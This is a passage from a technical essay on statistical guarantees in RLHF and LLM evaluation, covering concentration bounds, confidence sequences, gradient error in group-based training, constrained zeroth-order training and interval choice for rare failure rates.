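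These are worst-case figures. For even comparisons, *On the normal approximation to symmetric binomial distributions* (Hipp and Mattner, 2007) gives the best possible limit on the error, 1/√(2πn), which falls to 0.001 at about 159,000 judgments. Nearly all of this error arises because the number of wins is a whole number. Its distribution function therefore climbs in steps, and a smooth curve through the middle of a step is off by half the step's height. The usual remedy is a continuity correction, which evaluates the normal curve halfway between whole numbers. *Teachable Normal Approximations to Binomial and Related Probabilities or Confidence Bounds* (Mattner, 2025) limits the remaining error for one-sided probabilities to 0.034/n, which falls to 0.001 at 34 judgments. There is no equally simple result for uneven comparisons.

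An error of 0.001 hardly matters at δ = 0.05, but at δ = 10⁻⁶ the true failure probability could be a thousand times the stated one. For evenly matched comparisons, reducing the uncorrected limit on this error to 10⁻⁶ takes 159 billion judgments.

The danger arises when the data are skewed. Suppose the worse answer wins 5% of comparisons, and a developer wants to know how many of these upsets would be implausible in 1,000 comparisons. The table gives the smallest number of upsets that is reached or exceeded with probability at most δ. The last column uses the version of Hoeffding's inequality that takes the 5% rate into account, P(share of upsets ≥ q) ≤ e^(−n·KL(q, 0.05)), where KL(q, 0.05) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between yes-or-no variables with rates q and 0.05.

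| δ | Exact | Normal approximation | Hoeffding with known rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63 | 62 | 68 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 87 | 83 | 91 |

At δ = 0.05 the normal threshold is almost right, with a true probability of 5.1%. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the true probability is 6.8 times the stated one, and a continuity correction only raises the threshold to 84. The distance between the inequality's threshold and the expected 50 upsets is 38% too large at δ = 0.05 but only 11% too large at 10⁻⁶. The case for a concentration inequality therefore gets stronger as δ shrinks, at least when the inequality uses what is known about the variance.

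### Rates without constants

A bound with an unspecified constant C gives only a rate. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit, but the limit could be 0.01 or 100. The constant can be enormous, as in Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy's bound for Gaussian features, where it was 4 · 10¹³. Li and Yan prove their bound on the total loss from exploration with an unspecified C and a failure probability of order T⁻¹⁰, where T is the number of rounds. Since "of order" leaves another constant unspecified, nobody can calculate either the limit or how often it fails. The bound still serves their purpose of showing that the loss needn't grow exponentially, but it couldn't be used in a safety claim.

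Explicit constants don't guarantee a useful number either. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, drop the Bradley–Terry model and choose from a list of N candidate preference functions, one of which must be correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, their pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most

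4 · √(2K · log(N/δ)/n),

where K measures data coverage. The shortfall is mainly in win probability, so a limit above 1 means little. Take 4,096 weights stored at 16 bits each, for which log N is about 45,400, and suppose K is 1. The limit is then 8.5 at 20,000 comparisons, and it falls to 0.1 only at 145 million. Going from δ = 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ changes this by a fiftieth of a percent, because the size of the list dwarfs everything else.

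K is unlikely to be near 1. Ye and colleagues expect it to become very large in realistic cases, and they cite an RLHF run in which the trained policy gave an answer, on average, more than e²⁵ times the probability that the starting model gave it.

### How large is 1/κ²?

In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the required sample size is proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the minimum slope and depends only on the largest reward difference the model allows.

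| Largest reward difference | Better answer wins | 1/κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 26 |
| 3 | 95% | 490 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 485 million |

Allowing differences of 5 rather than 1 changes the sample size in the bound by a factor of almost 900, though few developers would think about this modelling choice for long.

Likelihood-based confidence sets such as the one in the previous section avoid this factor. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, construct one with every constant specified. For feature differences of length at most 1 and a known limit B on the signal strength, it contains every allowed θ whose log-likelihood falls short of the maximum by at most

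log(1/δ) + d · log(2eB(1 + B/2)n/d).

If the argument of the second logarithm is below e, e replaces it. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, raising B from 1 to 5 increases this threshold by 37%, from 673 to 919. An earlier set by the same three researchers multiplied log(1/δ) by B, which matters most when δ is small.

The exponential factor hasn't disappeared entirely, because such a set determines a reward difference only as precisely as the information in people's comparisons allows. A few lopsided pairs no longer loosen the bound for the whole dataset, but if every pair is lopsided, the set is rightly large because the comparisons contain little information.

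Choosing comparisons better can help here. Li and Yan give an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, R and R − 2. If the developer always compares a new answer with one from a starting model that nearly always gives the worst answer, both good answers win almost every time. At R = 10, the best answer is expected to lose 0.5 of 10,000 comparisons and the second best 3.4. They prove that with this kind of exploration, there can be a probability of at least 1/64 that a policy stays clearly below the best for a number of rounds exponential in R. Comparing the two good answers with each other would quickly show which is better, since the best one wins 88% of the time.

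Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this into an algorithm. It runs in stages, and each stage's policy supplies the opposing answers in the next, so the opponent improves along with the policy. By the key lemma, if an answer's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, then its reward falls short of the best answer's by at most 20R times the gap between the two answers' win probabilities against that opponent, where R is now the range of rewards. Estimating win probabilities doesn't involve κ, so the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially in R.

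### Looking at the data more than once

All of this assumes one estimate from a sample whose size was set in advance. Developers who collect feedback in rounds compute many estimates, and they may stop when they get a result they like. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two models, and a developer computes a 95% normal interval at evenly spaced points during collection, planning to stop as soon as it excludes 50%. The chance of wrongly finding a preference for one model is 19% with 10 checks and 37% with 100. With no limit on the number of checks, a false finding is certain eventually.

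The simplest remedy is to split δ by the union bound, so that each of T looks gets δ/T. If T isn't known in advance, look number t can get δ/(t(t + 1)), since these shares add up to δ. The amount of extra data needed depends on the form of the bound. At d = 100 and δ = 0.05, a thousand looks require 7% more data than a single look if the required sample size is proportional to d + log(1/δ), but a thousand times as much under Chebyshev's inequality.

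Splitting is wasteful when looks are frequent, because consecutive estimates share nearly all their data and tend to fail together. A confidence sequence takes advantage of this. It is a series of intervals (or sets) C₁, C₂, … with

P(θ₀ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary finite-sample interval satisfies P(θ₀ lies in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ for each n separately. A confidence sequence satisfies the stronger condition P(θ₀ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ, so the developer can check the interval after each judgment and stop for any reason without losing the guarantee. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct these sequences for averages under several tail conditions, without assuming a particular distribution.

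*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof for preference models. The proof uses an algorithm that forecasts the probability of each judgment before it arrives. Let Mₙ be the probability that the forecasts gave to the first n judgments, divided by their probability under the true θ₀. The expected value of this ratio after the next judgment equals its current value, because the true probabilities cancel and the forecast probabilities sum to 1. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, the probability that Mₙ ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence set at time n contains every θ for which the ratio, computed with θ in place of θ₀, is still below 1/δ.

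This argument does not require independent comparisons, so the guarantee still holds when developers query annotators adaptively, choosing each pair based on all earlier judgments. Each judgment must follow the assumed model, given the pair shown.

A confidence set for a single win rate can be built by forecasting that the next judgment will be a win with probability (wins so far + 1)/(judgments so far + 2). After 60 wins in 100 judgments, the 95% confidence set runs from 0.441 to 0.746. Its half-width is 0.153, compared with 0.136 for Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid only if the data are checked once.

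With d weights, the threshold is log(1/δ) plus the regret, which is the total log loss of the forecasts minus that of the best θ chosen in hindsight. Clerico and colleagues point out that nobody has to run the forecasting algorithm, because proving that a low-regret algorithm exists is enough to justify a confidence set around the MLE.

The set by Lee and colleagues is also a confidence sequence. At d = 100, n = 10,000 and B = 5, its threshold is 919, compared with 564 for the set by Chardon and colleagues. The second set needs no limit on B, but the developer must fix all pairs in advance. When pairs instead arrive one at a time, the worst-case regret of forecasts from the logistic model itself grows with the signal strength, so bounds derived from that regret can become useless when B is large.

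### Approximate confidence sequences

Finite-sample confidence sequences are wide partly because they hold at every n, however small, and partly because they remain valid however long data collection continues. They also require a known limit on the data or its tails. Asymptotic confidence sequences relax the small-sample guarantee and the need for a known limit. According to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), they need only moment conditions about as weak as those behind ordinary normal intervals. If the developer begins looking after m observations, the chance that all later intervals contain the true value tends to at least 1 − δ as m grows.

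Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, also construct intervals that hold simultaneously over a limited range of sample sizes, from m to Δm, where the developer chooses the factor Δ. Setting Δ = 1 gives the ordinary normal interval. The simplest version replaces the normal interval's multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, about 3.1 when Δ = 100. Another version is very wide at the start of the range and narrow at the end. Both are continuous counterparts of stopping rules from the 1970s for experiments with a few planned looks at the data.

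The table gives half-widths of 95% intervals when 60% of judgments are wins. The two horizons run from 100 to 10,000 judgments.

| Method | Valid for | At n = 100 | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | one look, approximately | 0.096 | 0.0096 |
| Hoeffding | one look | 0.136 | 0.0136 |
| Horizon, constant multiplier | all looks in the range, approximately | 0.150 | 0.0150 |
| Horizon, narrow at the end | all looks in the range, approximately | over 1 | 0.0110 |
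| Confidence sequence | all looks, forever | 0.153 | 0.0188 |

For a developer who expects to collect all 10,000 judgments but wants the option of stopping early if the result is overwhelming, the horizon that narrows at the end adds only 14% to the final width. With 100 judgments, the finite-sample sequence is about as narrow as the approximate one with a constant multiplier, so there is little reason to accept the approximation.

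The approximate versions share the normal approximation's weaknesses. The theorems don't specify how large m must be, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ the multiplier comes from the far tail of the normal curve, where the approximation also made the alarm threshold for upsets too low. These versions suit a running win rate at δ = 0.05 much better than a claim about one-in-a-million failures.

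## How accurate is a gradient estimated from human comparisons, and can it keep training safe?

The gradient estimate in RLHF is an average of the vectors r̂(x, y) · ∇ log π(y given x) over N answers sampled from the policy. This average differs from the gradient of the true expected reward because the batch contains only some of the answers the policy could give, and because r̂ isn't the true reward r.

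### Sampling error and bias

Suppose the N vectors are independent and none is longer than M. The mean squared length of the sampling error is then at most M²/N, so its mean length is at most M/√N. Replacing one vector moves the average by at most 2M/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to any quantity that no single observation can change by much, limits how far the length can exceed its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

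sampling error ≤ M(1 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √N.

At δ = 0.05 the limit is 3.4M/√N, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 6.3M/√N. The number of policy parameters doesn't appear in the limit, but M may be large because ∇ log π is a sum over all the tokens of an answer.

The bias comes from the reward model's error e = r̂ − r, which shifts the expected gradient by E[e · ∇ log π]. For each prompt, ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's answers, so an error that is the same for every answer has no effect. Only errors in reward differences matter. If MSE is the mean squared error in reward differences over the pairs that annotators compare, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

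bias ≤ √(K · MSE / 2) · √(E‖∇ log π‖²).

K is the data coverage coefficient from the analysis of greedy sampling, except that it uses the current policy instead of the starting model and counts only pairs of different answers. The bound doesn't depend on N, so sampling more answers doesn't reduce the bias. Only more or better comparisons reduce it. K can grow as training moves the policy away from the answers people judged.

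Suppose a policy gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and A's true reward is higher by 0.1. The true gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.025. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 4,800 sampled answers, which a computer can generate in minutes, keep the sampling error below 0.025 with at least 95% probability. But if the reward model is trained on 100 human comparisons of A and B, B wins a majority of them 27% of the time, and the estimated gradient then points the wrong way however many answers the developer samples. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 1,100 comparisons.

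Sampling errors also partly cancel over training because each step uses a fresh batch, but the bias does not cancel because it comes from the same reward model at every step.

### Gradients from groups of answers

Much recent work on the sampling error concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of g answers to each of b prompts and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Subtracting the average reward of the other g − 1 answers usually makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Proximal policy optimisation needs a separate neural network to estimate the baseline it subtracts. The rewards in GRPO often come from automatic checks of mathematical answers, but the same formulas apply to a learned reward.

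Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the gradient for one prompt is an average over all pairs of answers in the group, with each pair contributing

½ · (∇ log π(y₁) − ∇ log π(y₂)) · (r₁ − r₂).

Statisticians call such an average over pairs a U-statistic, and its variance has been known since the 1940s. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, use this to give the exact mean squared error:

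c₁/b + c₂/(bg) + c₃/(bg(g − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts, c₂ is the noise that would remain if the developer knew each prompt's expected reward, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating that expected reward from the group. With the total number of answers bg fixed, larger groups raise the first term and lower the third. The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

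This formula is exact for every b and g, so it is a finite-sample result, but it gives only the average squared error, with no failure probability. Markov's inequality would give a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, but with the same factor of 1/δ that made Chebyshev's inequality so weak at small δ. The bound for vectors of limited length depends on δ only through a logarithm, but here the independent vectors are the b group gradients, not the individual answers. With 1,024 answers in groups of 32, there are only 32 independent vectors, so for the same M the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.61M instead of the 0.11M for 1,024 independent vectors.

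Zhou and colleagues also bound the expected gap between the learned policy and the best one in terms of the gradient's mean squared error. As with full rankings and split pairs, a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller gap, so they also derive a limiting distribution. With a learning rate proportional to 1/i at step i, the number of steps times the gap tends to a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. As the groups grow, the weights approach those of an ideal algorithm that knows every prompt's expected reward.

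The theory assumes, roughly, that the gradient always has a component pointing towards the set of best policies, and nobody can check this assumption for a language model. It also assumes that the reward is correct. With a learned reward, the gap is measured in r̂, and the chi-squared limit gives no information about the bias.

In their experiment with a language model of 500 million parameters and 500 arithmetic questions, the gradient's error was close to the ideal algorithm's with groups of 8 and almost the same with groups of 32 or 64. They report that 32 was the best group size at nearly every stage of training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and call the optimum universal. I would not put much weight on this, since most differences between group sizes were statistically insignificant over five runs. The optimum they derive also can't change during training, because the constants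 in their upper bound are worst cases over all policies.

Gong and colleagues measured the gradient's error directly and found that the best group size changes during training and between datasets, so they re-estimate c₃/c₁ as training proceeds. When c₁ is small, a slight error in its estimate changes the ratio greatly, and correcting the estimate's upward bias can make this worse by moving it closer to zero. They again use pessimism, penalising each candidate group size by the standard error of its estimated gradient error. Models trained this way did better than those trained with fixed group sizes, though training took somewhat longer.

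### Asking people which policy is better

Training without a reward model avoids reward-model bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) cites overfitting and unreliable scores for unfamiliar answers as reasons to avoid reward models. Its method works for problems with a small, finite set of situations and actions. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) extends the idea to policies with parameters, such as neural networks.

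Let w be the d policy parameters and V(w) the policy's expected reward. Each update of their algorithm takes five steps:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and perturb the policy to w + μv, where μ is a small number.
2. Sample N pairs of results, one from the current policy and one from the perturbed policy.
3. Ask k evaluators which result in each pair is better, and let p̂ be the share who prefer the perturbed policy's.
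4. Convert p̂ into a reward difference by inverting the link function, the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry this gives log(p̂/(1 − p̂)).
5. Average the N differences, multiply by (d/μ)v, and move w a little in the resulting direction.

The update moves towards the perturbed policy if it is better and away from it if it is worse. The factor d is needed because vvᵀ averages to the identity matrix divided by d, so a random direction v captures only a fraction of the gradient on average.

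This removes the reward model but introduces other biases. Perturbing by μ instead of an infinitesimal amount gives a bias of at most dM_Vμ/2, where M_V bounds the curvature of V. Inverting the link function adds another because the logarithm is curved, so log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) is biased even though the share p̂ is right on average. For a true reward difference z and many evaluators, the average estimate is too far from zero by about sinh(z)/k. At z = 3 and k = 100, the error is 0.10, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. The factor d/μ then multiplies this error, so μ can't be made very small.

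Zhang and Ying bound the inversion bias by a term of order 1/√k, ignoring logarithms. They prove that the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen training step falls to ε after at most order d⁸/ε⁵ judgments, where d is the number of parameters and the bound leaves out logarithms and the length of the task. Doubling d multiplies this bound by 256. The guarantee holds only on average, and a policy with a small gradient may still be far from the best one.

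Zhang and Ying tested their method on a simulated 5 × 5 grid in which an agent collects rewards but sometimes moves in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Each update used 1,000 pairs with 1,000 simulated evaluators per pair, or a million judgments. The final policy earned an average of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a policy trained by proximal policy optimisation on a learned reward model, with a reported margin of 0.09 on each figure. The advantage was larger, 2.13 to 1.72, when the simulated evaluators followed a different preference model that was supplied to the new method but not to the reward model. With 100 evaluators per pair, the figures were 2.02 and 1.63. They acknowledge that the number of human queries may limit the method's practical use.

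### Why one random direction isn't enough

Keeping every update safe requires more than a gradient that is right on average, though such a gradient can be enough for slow progress over thousands of updates. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder problem.

In the algorithm of Zhang and Ying, all N pairs of an update share one direction v. If N and k were infinite and μ negligible, the estimate would be d(∇Vᵀv)v. Its average over v equals ∇V, but each single estimate points along v or directly away from it, whatever the direction of the gradient. The mean squared error is (d − 1)‖∇V‖². With 18 parameters, the root-mean-square error is 4.1 times the length of the gradient, and no amount of human feedback reduces it.

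Chen and colleagues instead draw a separate direction for each pair, so the estimate is an average of N independent vectors and concentrates around its mean. In the same noise-free case, the typical error with 1,024 pairs falls from 4.1 to 0.13 times the gradient's length.

With a shared direction v, the N pairs measure precisely how fast each safety measure changes along v. The update would also move along v, so these measurements are enough to limit the length of that one step. The paper's claim that an update can't be certified as safe with a shared direction therefore goes slightly too far. However, a shared direction can't provide an accurate gradient, which the paper's proof needs to show that the policy moves away from a constraint when it gets close.

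Their other change is to generate both results in a pair from the same random seed. The results are then identical until the two policies choose differently, which rarely happens when μ is small. Sharing the seed removes much of the noise that the factor d/μ would otherwise magnify.

They also reduce the inversion bias. Earlier methods clipped p̂ to the range of probabilities that the largest possible reward difference allows. Clipping puts a kink in the inverse link function, so Chen and colleagues extend the function beyond this range with straight lines that match its slope at the ends. A Taylor expansion then works everywhere. Its first-order term averages to zero, because p̂ is right on average, and the rest is at most half the largest second derivative L₂ times the variance of p̂. The variance is at most 1/(4k), so

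inversion bias ≤ L₂/(8k).

The bias is therefore of order 1/k instead of 1/√k.

### Staying within the constraints

The policy should be as helpful as possible while each of several harmlessness scores stays above a threshold. The margin is the score minus its threshold, and a policy is feasible if all its margins are positive. The scores are averages, so a feasible policy can still give some harmful answers. Chen and colleagues require every policy that generates data to be feasible, including the perturbed ones, since evaluators see their answers too.

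Their algorithm uses gradient ascent to maximize a log-barrier objective, helpfulness + η · Σ log(marginᵢ), where η is a small weight. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the gradient pushes the policy away from violating that constraint. Training must start from a policy known to satisfy all the constraints.

The algorithm first estimates the margins. Evaluators judge whether each of N_c sampled results meets each threshold, and the same inversion turns their answers into an average margin. The distance that the theorem allows between this estimate and the true margin, which is its confidence width, is

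w_c = ε_H + L₂/(8k) + (R + L) · √(2ι/N_c), with ι = log(2(2m + 1)/δ) + 1/4.

Here ε_H is the error from cutting off long tasks, R is the largest possible total score, L is the steepest slope of the inverse link function, and m is the number of constraints. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The algorithm subtracts w_c from the estimate to get a lower bound α on the margin. The corresponding width for the gradients, w_g, is the sum of the cut-off error, the perturbation bias dM_Vμ/2, the inversion bias times d/μ, and a sampling term from a Bernstein inequality for vectors.

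The widths then determine the step. Let β be an upper bound on how fast a margin can change in the direction of the update, calculated as the estimated rate plus w_g. The algorithm limits the length of the step to

α / (√(M_V · α) + 2β).

A step of length u lowers the margin by at most βu + M_V u²/2, which is no more than α/2 at the longest allowed step. For example, with α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and M_V = 0.5, the longest allowed step is 0.39 and lowers the margin by at most 0.08. If a wide confidence interval raises β to 1, the longest allowed step is only 0.09. Poor estimates therefore slow training but don't make it unsafe. The algorithm also limits the step so that the barrier objective doesn't decrease.

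Repeated halving could still bring a margin arbitrarily close to zero. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues assume that near the constraints, some direction always increases all the small margins at once. They prove that once the smallest margin falls below a certain level, the product of the small margins can't decrease. No margin therefore ever falls below some positive minimum, and they choose μ so that a perturbation reduces a margin by at most half of that minimum.

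Each iteration estimates 2m + 1 quantities, namely one helpfulness gradient, m harmlessness gradients and m margins. A union bound over these estimates and another over the T iterations give the theorem that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy executed during training is feasible.

Under further assumptions, the final policy is also within about ε of the best feasible one, ignoring constants and a logarithm. This takes of order

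ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

human judgments, again without logarithms. The first term comes from the margins, which need an accuracy of order ε² because the barrier gradient divides by them. Chen and colleagues emphasise that this leading term doesn't depend on d. But it is the larger of the two only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which for 18 parameters is about one in two million. At any accuracy a developer would ask for, the number of parameters matters a great deal.

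### The experiments

The comparison method, a primal–dual method that Liu, Kline and Wei published in 2026, gives each constraint a penalty weight and increases it while the policy violates that constraint. The policy tends to overshoot before the weight is large enough to correct it, so it meets the constraints on average over training but not at every step.

The synthetic problem had six states, three actions, three constraints and 18 policy parameters. Chen and colleagues simulated all evaluators with the Bradley–Terry model and ran 2,000 iterations from ten random seeds, once with 64 evaluators per query and once with 8. The best feasible policy has a reward of 5.31, and the starting policy has a reward of 3.87.

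The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained only eight parameters, for 300 iterations with three seeds. For each query, 256 simulated evaluators based their answers on hidden scores from two existing models that rate helpfulness and harm.

| Experiment | Method | Infeasible iterates | Smallest margin of an iterate | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 64 evaluators | Log-barrier | 0% | 0.081 | 0.58 below best reward |
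| Synthetic, 64 evaluators | Primal–dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 below |
| Synthetic, 8 evaluators | Log-barrier | 0% | 0.127 | 0.93 below |
| Synthetic, 8 evaluators | Primal–dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 below |
| Language model | Log-barrier | 0% | 0.025 | Helpfulness 2.74 |
| Language model | Primal–dual | 43.5% | −0.512 | Helpfulness 2.94 |

An iterate is the policy at the start of an iteration. In the synthetic problem, the log-barrier method's perturbed policies also stayed feasible, with smallest margins of 0.052 and 0.048.

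Safety clearly limited performance. The log-barrier method closed about 60% of the gap between the starting reward and the best one with 64 evaluators, and about 35% with 8. It raised the language model's helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal–dual method reached 2.94, or 2.86 counting only its feasible iterates, so breaking the constraints explains only part of its advantage.

The language-model result is a little weaker than it appears in the table. The smallest margin, 0.025, is an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05, so the policy with that margin may have been infeasible. The appendix reports only the average margin of the perturbed policies at each iteration, so individual perturbed policies could have been infeasible. The experiments also don't test the argument about shared directions, because Chen and colleagues gave the primal–dual method independent directions in the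 synthetic problem and the same estimator as their own method in the language-model experiment.

The experiments used far more feedback than the PRISM application discussed earlier, which had about 34,000 training comparisons. By the algorithm's count, each synthetic run with 64 evaluators used 1.3 billion simulated judgments, and each language-model run used 157 million, to train eight parameters.

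### Does the theorem cover these runs?

The theorem guarantees nothing at the settings used in the experiments, because its lower bound on the probability of success, 1 − Tδ, is negative. Both synthetic experiments used δ = 0.05 and T = 2,000, which gives −99, and the language-model experiment used δ = 0.1 and T = 300, which gives −29. This particular problem would be easy to fix. In the synthetic experiments, setting δ to 0.05/2,000 would bring the total failure probability down to 5% and widen the sampling term of w_c by only about half.

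The widths are a much bigger problem. In the synthetic problem, R is 6.67. At a reward difference of that size, the inverse link function has slope L = 788, which is 1/κ, the inverse of the minimum slope that made earlier bounds so large. With 64 evaluators and N_c = 2,048, the sampling term of w_c is

(6.67 + 788) · √(2 · 5.88/2,048) ≈ 60.

The three margins at the start were 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. The 60 is the smaller of the width's two terms. L₂ is about 619,000, so the inversion bias adds 619,000/(8 · 64) ≈ 1,209. The full width is about 1,270, for a score that can only lie between 0 and 6.67. With these widths, every lower bound would be negative and the algorithm could not take its first step. Reducing each term to 0.05 would take about 1.5 million evaluators for each of 3 billion results, at every iteration.

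In the appendix, Chen and colleagues make the experiments feasible by replacing the formula for w_c with 2.5 times the empirical standard error of the margin estimate, plus the cut-off error of 0.01. They leave out the inversion bias and also use standard errors for the gradient width. The resulting intervals are essentially based on the normal approximation.

Much of the gap between 1,270 and the width they used comes from loose steps in the proof. The proof allows each inverted answer to be as large as 794, but with the straight-line extension it can't exceed 7.67, even if all evaluators agree. By direct calculation, the largest possible inversion bias with 64 evaluators is about 1.4, not 1,209. The table shows how these smaller values change each part of the width. The last column assumes that the individual margin estimates have a standard deviation of 1.

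| Part of the width | Theorem's formula | Same method, actual range | As used in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inversion bias | 1,209 | 1.4 | left out |
| Sampling error | 60 | 0.57 | 0.055 |

An empirical Bernstein inequality would reduce the 0.57 to about 0.17 under the same assumption, which is less than the smallest starting margin. Spreading a total failure probability of 5% over 2,000 iterations would raise the bound to 0.35, so this sample size is nearly large enough for a useful finite-sample bound on the sampling error. The inversion bias is harder to bound, because its worst-case value of 1.4 comes from results far from the threshold. If results never differed from their threshold by more than 2, the bias would be at most about 0.06, but someone would have to establish that first.

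Leaving out the bias is risky because inversion exaggerates differences, which makes a safe-looking policy look even safer. When a result exceeds its threshold by 0.5, the average estimate is 0.51 with 64 evaluators and 0.68 with 8. Sampling more results doesn't correct this bias.

The step size also depends on the curvature limit M_V, for which the experiments used an unproven value of 0.5. That is five times the largest curvature measured along the runs, but the general formula gives about 111 for this kind of policy. A developer who needs the first run to be safe can't choose M_V from measurements like these, because the curvature along a run can't be measured beforehand.

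Even if the normal approximation is correct and there is no bias, with a multiplier of 2.5 each lower bound exceeds the true margin 0.6% of the time. With three margins and 2,000 iterations, this should happen about 37 times per run. The runs probably stayed feasible anyway because each step is limited to half of the lower bound, so a step stays within the true margin even when the bound is slightly too high.

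The experiments are therefore good evidence that a log-barrier with cautious steps avoids the oscillations of a primal–dual method, but weak evidence that runs rarely violate a constraint. Even if a quarter of all runs did, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no violations in ten runs.

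## Which error bars can be trusted for rare failures and small tests?

After training, a developer runs the model on a sample of prompts and counts the failures. If the prompts are independent, the count has a binomial distribution, so the failure rate is much easier to analyse than reward parameters or gradients. The choice of error bar still matters a lot, because good models rarely fail and tests written by experts tend to be small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a legal dataset of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build.

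### How often do normal intervals contain the truth?

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate the spread by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every size.

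The Bayesian result was guaranteed because the simulation drew the true rates from the intervals' own prior. Averaged over that prior, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the truth exactly 95% of the time. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, but this problem shrank quickly with more data.

The 92.5% figure is also an average over all success rates, and only about one in 100 of the true rates corresponded to a failure rate below 1%. The table therefore gives the exact binomial coverage of nominal 95% intervals from 100 trials at specific failure rates.

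| Interval | True rate 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.5% | 63.3% | 87.7% | 94.3% |
| Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior | 90.5% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

The normal interval does so badly on the left because it has zero width when a test has no failures. This happens in 37% of 100-prompt tests when the true failure rate is 1%.

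### Wilson or Clopper–Pearson?

The normal interval takes its standard error from the observed rate p̂. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate rate p would imply, and keeps every p with

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving this quadratic inequality gives the Wilson interval, which is centred between p̂ and one half, as if about two successes and two failures had been added to the data. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The normal interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%.

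The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one or lower would have probability 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high or higher would have the same probability. Its coverage is at least 95% for every n and p, and usually higher, because the count is a whole number and the error probabilities can't be set to exactly 2.5%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide and prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for a single pass rate, after simulating tests with fewer than 100 items and pass rates from 2% to 98%. For comparing two models on the same questions, however, Arawjo found a frequentist method with better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues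 propose.

Whether Clopper–Pearson is too wide depends on what the 95% means. Coverage of 95% on average may be enough for someone who reports many benchmark scores, but a guarantee has to hold whatever the true rate is, and Wilson's doesn't. With three runs and a true failure rate of 6%, the Wilson interval's coverage is only 83%, although *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes it as near-nominal even with three runs. For any larger n, its coverage is about 84% at some failure rate near 0.18/n.

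Those misses at low failure rates are mostly harmless for safety claims, which need only an upper limit, because they occur when a test happens to contain more failures than expected and the whole interval lies above the true rate. With 300 trials and no failures, the case that matters most here, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.26% for Wilson and 1.22% for the exact Clopper–Pearson method, so the exact interval is narrower.

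### Large benchmarks

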